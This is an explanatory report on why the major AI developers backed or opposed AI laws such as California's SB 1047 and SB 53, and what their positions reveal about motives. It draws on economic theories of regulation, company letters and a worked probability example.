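# Why AI companies take different positions on AI laws, and what this shows about their motives

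## What laws are at issue, and what can a company's position on them reveal?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems disagree publicly about how governments should regulate AI. Most of the debate is among six American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Since 2024 they have disagreed over a series of bills, most of them in state legislatures. Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53, which became law. Microsoft asked for a law against fraud that uses AI-generated fakes, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed several bills or tried to limit them. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their positions in 2026.

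People on every side read motives into companies' positions on AI laws. A company may ask for regulation because it fears its own technology, or because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more. It may fight regulation to protect its revenue, or because its leaders think the danger is small. Telling these motives apart takes some knowledge of what the laws would do and whom they would burden.

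### The laws

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. In SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. According to the staff analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), most of the duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

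The threshold can leave it partly unclear which companies a law covers, even though coverage ought to matter a good deal to a company deciding whether to back the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above the threshold. Yet Anthropic told California's legislators that the bill would govern systems from developers like itself.

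A frontier rule is a law that puts duties on the developers of such models. For example, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. RAISE is also a transparency law, meaning a frontier rule that requires disclosure and reporting but no outside check of the model. An early version required an outside check, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Other bills require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the developer's safety practices, or an outside evaluation of the models themselves. Illinois approved a bill with a mandatory outside check in 2026.

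A narrow harm law targets one specific use or injury. The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced that March, would make it a crime to pose as another person, real or imaginary, in a convincing digital fake with intent to defraud. The offence would carry up to three years in prison for the fraudster and would create no new duty for the company whose model produced the fake.

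Federal preemption is a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The fight over such proposals continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

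### How a company takes a position

The most formal way for a company to take a position on a bill is to register that position. Committees in the California legislature publish lists of each bill's supporters and opponents, with intermediate positions such as "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". On the 11 September 2025 list for SB 53, Anthropic is in support. Two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, are opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet are listed as "oppose unless amended". Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are not on the list. A registered position applies to the bill's text at the time, and the Assembly committee's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to react to amendments printed only the week before.

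Companies also write letters, to legislators while a bill is moving and to the governor once it has passed and awaits a signature or veto. Letters are more useful than an entry on a list because they give reasons, and companies often use them to bargain, naming the clauses they want removed. Executives and lobbyists also testify at hearings. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. One of them, a former congressional staffer, described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials, who mixed helpful information with points that suited the exchange.

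Companies do much of their lobbying through trade groups, associations that lobby for their members. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these groups generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that large corporations have more control over the groups' decisions. A company can therefore stay silent, or even appear to support regulation, while a trade group it funds opposes a bill. Companies and their executives can also give money to candidates or to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

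Most lobbying, though, happens in meetings that leave little public trace. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Their interviewees came from government, universities and advocacy groups, and none worked at a company developing general-purpose models, so this is an outside view of the firms. Still, it is a reason to consider a company's public endorsement of a law alongside the rest of its conduct.

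### Three explanations

According to the business-model explanation, a firm opposes rules that would burden the way it makes and sells its models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The firm that publishes it cannot recall it or watch what people do with it, so a law that holds the firm responsible for later versions is a serious threat. The same clause barely affects a firm that sells access through its own servers. In their letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the state to clarify that a developer's duties end where an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model. The explanation also fits what three of the experts told Wei and colleagues, that companies push for rules on individual uses of AI in place of rules on the general-purpose models they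 sell. A narrow harm law fits that preference well.

The market-position explanation holds that a firm backs rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the firm itself. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power would want rules rather than cash because new entrants would flock in to share a subsidy, whereas a rule can keep them out. One of his examples was the weight limit on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Railroads were not the only influence on these limits. Across the 48 states, limits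 were tighter where railroads' hauls were short and trucks threatened them most, and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

Writers on AI usually call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry or firm shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article they discuss. Capture can also mean weak rules or none, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry would get rules that were too weak, or no rules.

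*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why a company's support for a law does not by itself reveal its motive. As a government economist, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations and expected industry to welcome his efforts to trim them. To his surprise, company representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He compares this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut.

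Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a costly rule pays. They model one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A rule that raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, pushes up the market price, and the dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. In symbols, the rule pays if

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + [1 / (1 − σ)] × [ε / ε_s])

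where ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC the rise in the rivals' marginal cost, σ the dominant firm's market share, ε the responsiveness of demand to price, and ε_s the responsiveness of the rivals' supply. With invented values of σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and ε_s = 1, the right-hand side is one half. The dominant firm would then welcome any rule that cost it less than half as much per unit as it cost its rivals. At the extreme, they note, a compulsory product standard can shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

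The market-position explanation fits AI only loosely, because several very large firms compete at the frontier and no single one dominates a fringe of smaller firms. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop and colleagues, 1984) showed that a rule raises the market price through marginal costs. Writing a safety plan barely affects those, since it costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A firm deciding whether to enter the market considers total cost, but SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. One economist told Wei and colleagues that talk of regulatory barriers to entry makes no sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The explanation looks stronger for audits, which could delay every release, and for rules on open-weight models, which could remove a rival's product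 altogether.

The risk-view explanation is that a firm backs rules because its leaders believe the danger is real and the rules reduce it. Leaders can just as sincerely oppose a bill because they think the danger is remote or the bill is badly drafted, a possibility that critics of the industry often leave out.

Letters on SB 53 show that the same argument can come from concern about safety or from commercial interest. Anthropic wrote that the bill would turn practices it already followed into law for every covered developer, and that without it companies might cut back on safety to compete. A firm worried about safety would make this argument, but so would one that has already paid for its safety program and wants competitors to pay for theirs. The trade groups on the other side wrote that the bill should apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since small firms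 can also build dangerous models. This too could be a sincere worry about safety, but the change would also place the burden on smaller competitors.

The table below shows what each explanation predicts. A liability shield, listed in one row, is a provision that protects developers who meet set conditions from lawsuits over certain harms.

| Subject of the rule | Business model | Market position | Risk views (leaders who see serious danger) |
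| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Accepts it if the firm already publishes such documents; resists if secrecy protects its products | Backs it if the firm already complies and rivals do not | Backs it, and asks for more |
| Third-party audits | Opposes them if they delay releases or expose trade secrets | Backs them only if rivals would find them harder to pass or pay for | Backs them even at a cost to itself |
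| Liability | Opposes liability for what customers do; wants a shield | Backs liability that rivals cannot afford, or a shield whose conditions it already meets | Accepts liability for severe harm; opposes easy shields |
| Open-weight models | Opposes limits if it releases weights; otherwise has little at stake | Backs limits if its rivals release weights | Backs limits on dangerous models, its own included |
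| Federal preemption | Backs it, since one set of rules is cheaper than fifty | Backs it if the federal rule suits the firm better than its rivals | Opposes it unless a strong federal rule replaces the state laws |

All three explanations predict that a firm that already publishes its safety plans will support disclosure rules. They predict different positions on audits and liability, and they differ most when a rule would hurt the firm that endorses it.

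### When a position counts as evidence

A company's position on a law is evidence of its motive only if one explanation makes that position more likely than another does. A small calculation, in which all the percentages are invented, shows how much difference this makes.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI companies, 50 act from sincere concern about AI risk and 50 from self-interest. When a light disclosure law is proposed, 80% of the sincere companies (40) endorse it. So do 60% of the self-interested ones (30), because the law would cost them little and endorsing it earns goodwill. An observer who knows only that a company endorsed the law should put the chance that it is sincere at 40 in 70, or 57%, up from 50% before the endorsement.

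Now the legislature proposes a strict law with compulsory audits. Sixty percent of the sincere companies endorse it, as do 20% of the self-interested ones. That makes 30 sincere endorsers and 10 self-interested ones, so the chance that an endorser is sincere rises to 75%. Fewer companies of either kind endorse the strict law, but each endorsement is stronger evidence of sincerity. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 60 to 20 in this case and 80 to 60 in the other.

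Refusing to support a law is also evidence about a company's motives. Only 10 sincere companies decline to support the light law, compared with 20 self-interested ones, so the probability that a company is sincere falls from 50% to 33% if it won't support even mild disclosure. With these numbers, refusing the light law is stronger evidence than endorsing it.

A costly signal is an act so clearly against the firm's interests that it is hard to explain unless the stated motive is real. Endorsing a strict law comes close to being one. But CSIS found that the most demanding frontier AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have passed. The laws on the books are therefore mostly ones that a self-interested firm could live with, so endorsing them is weak evidence of a firm's motives. Positions on the tougher bills, including those that failed, are stronger evidence,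 though less so when a bill has no chance of passing, because praising it then carries little risk.

The calculation is weak because nobody can look up its inputs, such as how often a self-interested company would endorse an audit law. A critic who thinks the firm is better prepared for audits than its rivals might put that figure at 50% instead of 20%, and the same endorsement would then move the estimate only from 50% to 55%. Arguments about a company's motives are largely arguments about this number, and the way to make progress on it is to work out what the law would cost the company and its rivals. Salop and colleagues note that if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs, the self-serving explanation for backing it fails, though this does not prove the public-spirited one.

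Even with good estimates of cost, it is hard to infer a company's motives from its position, first because there are so few companies. About six American firms matter, and each explanation relies on a different trait: how the firm sells its models, where it stands against competitors, or what its leaders believe about risk. Three yes-or-no traits have eight possible combinations, which is more than the number of firms. A trait can also match the firms' positions by chance. If three of the six firms endorse a bill, and three share a trait unrelated to it, the two groups will be identical one time in 20. An observer who tries three such traits has about a 14% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

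The traits also occur together. Founders who worry about AI may choose to sell to cautious business customers, publish safety plans early and hire staff who share the worry. When a disclosure law arrives, such a firm already complies, its customers like the reputation it brings, and its leaders believe in the law. We can't tell from the endorsement alone which of these reasons led to it. Comparing the same company's positions at two dates helps somewhat, because much about the firm stays the same while the bill changes.

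Both a company's motives and a regulation's effects can be mixed. Salop and colleagues stress that a regulation can help consumers and enrich a group of producers at once. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts a similar point that the economist Sam Peltzman made about Stigler's argument. US rules that require new drugs to be proven safe and effective may do good on balance and still favor large established firms, which can bear the cost of the tests more easily than small ones. So evidence that a company profits from a safety rule does not settle whether the rule is good or whether the company would have backed it without the profit.

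Finally, a company's position is whatever the people inside and around it could agree on at the time. The founder may worry about catastrophe while the policy staff count votes, the lawyers look for legal exposure and the investors ask about the next release. A company's stated beliefs can also match its interests without anybody lying. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry groups sometimes support people whose real convictions happen to match their own, which is easier than paying someone to change a view. Similarly, the people who end up speaking for a company may be those whose honest opinions about regulation suit the business.

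## How did AI companies line up on California's SB 1047 and SB 53?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Both bills aimed to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful models and applied to much the same handful of companies, but SB 53 required far less of them. Comparing a company's positions on the two bills therefore gives some idea of how much those positions depended on what the bill required and how much on the company itself.

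### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed that June, a developer planning to train such a model first had to be able to shut it down completely, protect it from theft, and write a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, get a certificate from an outside auditor.

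A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors and review the companies' annual certifications. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, and 30% for later violations. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Wiener cut the bill back on 15 August 2024, when it cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks went to an existing state agency. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and limited civil penalties to violations that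 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on further training of somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill. A few changes made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and by making the state's rules for auditors binding.

SB 1047 lost support in the Senate after it was softened. The Senate had approved the earlier version 32 to 1 in May. After the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 15 (CalMatters, 2024), the Senate agreed to it 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Eight members of Congress from California had already urged Newsom to veto it. A coalition of trade groups also urged a veto, arguing in a letter published by CCIA (2024) that no amendment could repair the bill.

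In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly criticised the bill's scope. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they involved sensitive data or important decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

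### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. One of its three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It did not seriously discuss legal liability, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

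Wiener built SB 53 on that report. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law lets each company set the safety standards in these documents.

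The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with SB 53, based mostly on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Company writes, publishes and follows it, and must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Company writes, publishes and follows it |
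| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| Third-party audit | Compulsory | Dropped; company describes any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | Dropped |
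| Oversight board | New Board of Frontier Models | Dropped |
| Liability for harm | Quality of the safety plan counts in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | No new liability |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company just for failing to publish a required document. The amended SB 1047 would have allowed a fine only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

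Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. Earlier versions would have required audits from 2030, covered developers with $100 million in revenue, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and protected contractors who reported dangers. By the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025, legislators had removed the audits and the contractors' protection, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

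Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not fully explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it misses the small, dangerous models he had worried about in 2024. It does address his complaint about strict standards for basic uses, because it sets very few standards. In a signing statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, he praised the law for protecting communities while the AI industry continued to thrive.

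### Where each company stood

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53, up to its signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", 23 July 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, 21 August 2024 | Endorsed it, 8 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed it, 21 August 2024 | Asked for a way to comply through other agreements, 11 August 2025; no stated position on the bill |
| Google | Opposed it, by August 2024 | None found |
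| Meta | Opposed it, June 2024 and again 29 August 2024 | Called it a "positive step", 29 September 2025, after Newsom signed it |
| Microsoft | Wrote to legislators by August 2024; clear position: none found | None found |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it, August 2024; company position: none found | None found |

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted letters from Google and Meta to California lawmakers about SB 1047. Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the worst places in the world to develop AI. Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for what other people did with them. Musk's endorsement was personal, but Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that xAI's head of legal also signed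 a letter supporting the bill.

In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was a national security matter, which federal agencies had the expertise to manage. He said a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but that states could still legislate on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but not to what the plans would contain.

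### Anthropic's terms for SB 1047

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of its amendments, and said it might or might not support it if they adopted only some.

Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that the state could sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company argued that officials with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things.

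Anthropic proposed that every covered developer should have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. It wrote that a court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse.

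The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. They removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and a rule requiring uniform prices for access to models and computing clusters. They also made the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. Wiener limited civil penalties more than Anthropic had asked, since Anthropic had been willing to let the state penalise a company for having no plan. He refused three other requests: a 15-day deadline for incident reports, an end to the identity checks on cloud customers, and much narrower protection for whistleblowers.

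Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Anthropic (2024) now placed the bill "halfway" between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Under the bill, companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, face liability that depended on how good the plans were, and have a reason to invest in safety research. Amodei called the burden feasible for companies like his. He still worried that the audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders might let the state intervene before any harm occurred.

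Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but CalMatters listed Anthropic among its supporters. KQED later called the company's support cautious, which is closer to what Amodei wrote.

The two letters of 21 August differed mainly in their forecasts about Congress. Amodei agreed with Kwon that the federal government might in theory be the right body to handle national security risks, but he did not expect Congress to act in time. Thirteen months later, when Newsom signed SB 53, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models. Waiting for Congress also suited any company that wanted to avoid new duties.

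### Did Anthropic weaken SB 1047?

Some of the bill's supporters thought that too much had been conceded for Anthropic's approval. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill was somewhat weaker after Anthropic's suggestions. Ari Kagan, a co-founder of the AI company Momentum and a cosponsor of the bill, told CalMatters that removing the Frontier Model Division weakened it, though he still wanted it to pass.

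Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, opposed SB 1047. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the amendments were more about optics than substance. In his view, they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

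The supporters were right about the text, since most of what Anthropic asked for removed a duty, a penalty or a regulator, and the requests that Wiener refused would have removed more. Anthropic answered that liability for an actual catastrophe would make companies more careful than rules written too early would. That argument is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Anthropic also expected a narrower bill to win broader support, but it did not among the big developers, as OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the amended version. A company that feared clumsy rules could have asked for the same amendments as one that simply wanted fewer rules.

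### Why Anthropic endorsed SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the week the legislature passed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on one. It repeated its argument to legislators that rivals should be held to its own practices, and praised the bill for exempting startups and for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

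That was a harsher judgment of SB 1047 than Anthropic had given in August 2024, when it called the bill's required safety plans flexible and noted that companies would decide the details.

SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for in July 2024. Companies decide what goes into their safety plans and have 15 days to report most incidents, cloud providers have no new duties, and the whistleblower rules cover employees but not contractors. But the law omits the liability for catastrophes that was central to Anthropic's proposal. Amodei had warned in August 2024 that disclosure alone could let companies announce very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further, because a company can be fined for breaking its own plan, but a company with a weak plan can easily comply with it.

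Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 listed three ways to improve the law: a better test of which models to cover, more detail about safety testing, and power for regulators to update the rules. It did not list liability or audits, and legislators had removed the audits shortly before. Anthropic may have settled for what could pass after the veto of SB 1047. Still, it asked for less in 2025 than it had offered in 2024, and the law it endorsed placed little burden on it.

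### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the Assembly was considering SB 53 and the bill still required audits. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name the bill. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

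OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code. It had also committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models for capabilities that matter to national security. It was therefore about to qualify by both routes, though it needed only one.

Lehane's proposal would have removed most of what SB 53 added. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* pointed out that companies following the EU's rules submit their safety documents privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 makes companies publish theirs. An agreement to let a federal agency test models for dangerous capabilities covers even less. Lehane asked the state to accept a company's signature on such an agreement and did not ask it to check that the agreement was as strict as California's law.

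He argued that federal experts can run tests that involve classified information, which a state cannot, and that Chinese companies would ignore California's rules and gain from the burden on their American competitors. He also urged the state to spare startups, which SB 53 already largely did, and warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law that builders often blame for delays.

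Transformer concluded that Lehane wanted to exempt companies that met looser standards elsewhere. It quoted Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who called the appeal to federal leadership disingenuous because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for a federal law. He suspected the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

It is fair to say that Lehane's letter opposed SB 53 in effect, though OpenAI never formally opposed the bill. Duplicate paperwork is a real burden, and the final law addresses it more narrowly than Lehane proposed. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's requirements if it is at least as strict. Lehane's version had no such condition and would probably have freed OpenAI from the law as soon as it took effect. His letter was still a step toward accepting state rules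 compared with Kwon's a year earlier, and in 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### The bill or the company?

Of the six companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have public positions on both bills, and all three were more favorable to SB 53 than to SB 1047. Meta's position changed most. On 29 August 2024 it told CalMatters that SB 1047 would stifle AI development and break with California's tradition of open-source innovation. After Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson told KQED that the company supported balanced regulation and that the law was a positive step toward it.

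Meta still published open-weight models in 2025 and competed with the same companies. SB 53 left out SB 1047's new liability for harm, compulsory audits and ban on releasing dangerous models, so Meta most likely changed its position because the bill was different. But Meta expressed its approval when it could no longer affect the outcome, so we can infer little from it about whether Meta would have supported the bill in the legislature.

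Companies also had less to gain from fighting SB 53. Most frontier developers other than Meta had signed the European code by then, Transformer noted, and so had already agreed to write safety frameworks and model reports. For them the bill added less work than it would have a year earlier. An attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws had also failed for the time being, and Newsom's own experts had recommended much of what the bill contained.

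The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 allow a closer comparison, because the companies' positions before and after them are only weeks apart. The amendments moved Anthropic from conditional support to tentative approval. Google and Meta opposed the bill both before and after the amendments, and OpenAI opposed the amended version. Because the companies were reacting to the same bill at the same time, the difference in their positions comes from the companies. Anthropic was willing to accept a stricter law than Meta or OpenAI was, though it would not support SB 1047 as it stood in July.

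Musk is an exception to the pattern of growing acceptance. He endorsed the stricter SB 1047, but neither he nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on the milder SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

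## Why did Elon Musk back SB 1047?

Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the state Assembly passed it. He called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, but thought California "should probably pass" the bill. He gave only a general reason, writing that he had called for AI regulation for over 20 years, as he would for "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public" (TRT World, *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests on AI*, 2024). He did not mention any of the bill's provisions.

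xAI itself did much less, at least in public. The company is not among the supporters or opponents that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in June 2024, though that list is two months older than Musk's post. It does not appear to have written to Wiener or Newsom, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Rob Keele, its head of legal, signed the AI employees' statement only as an individual. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, counts xAI as a supporter. It would be more accurate to say that Musk was one.

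### Concern about AI

Musk was warning about AI years before he founded xAI. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that he leaned toward some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. In July 2017 he urged a meeting of American governors to regulate AI before it caused a disaster. His best-known calls for regulation go back about ten years before the post, so his claim of "over 20 years" looks like an exaggeration, but they still count in his favor because they predate xAI.

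In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The letter, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. SB 1047 was far milder, so anyone who sincerely held the letter's views could easily have supported it. But Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the pause would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI. His remarks in 2014 and 2017 are better evidence of sincerity, because he had no such company then.

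Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher and Musk's safety adviser at xAI, also had a direct interest in SB 1047. He founded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. That would explain why Musk took an interest in a state bill. Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest, so he, at least, had lost money because of his position.

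Musk's endorsement was useful to the campaign for the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents in Silicon Valley were presenting the bill as an attempt by Democrats to crush progress, and it was hard to accuse Musk of that. He was also siding against investors such as Marc Andreessen, who opposed the bill, so he probably meant it when he wrote that some people would be upset.

### Rivalry with OpenAI

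OpenAI had come out against the bill five days before Musk's post, and he had reasons to enjoy taking the opposite side. He had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and recruited its former chief scientist (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He later fell out with Sam Altman, its chief executive, and sued the company twice, the second time in the same month as the post. xAI was about a year old and had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Because it was far behind OpenAI, it could gain from a law that slowed OpenAI down.

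The endorsement also embarrassed OpenAI. Musk was accusing the company in court of betraying its founding mission to benefit humanity, and he could now point out that it was opposing a safety bill. The timing is weak evidence of his motive, though, because the legislative session ended that week and anyone who wanted to influence the Assembly's vote had to speak up then.

Even if Musk held a grudge against OpenAI, backing SB 1047 would have improved xAI's market position only if the bill burdened xAI less than OpenAI, and it probably would not have. Both companies would have had the same duties above the same threshold. The bill had no revenue test, so safety plans and annual audits would have been a heavier burden for xAI, a young company with few customers, than for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety policies, whereas xAI did not publish even a draft until February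 2025. Musk had promised to leave California, but *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill would have covered xAI anyway.

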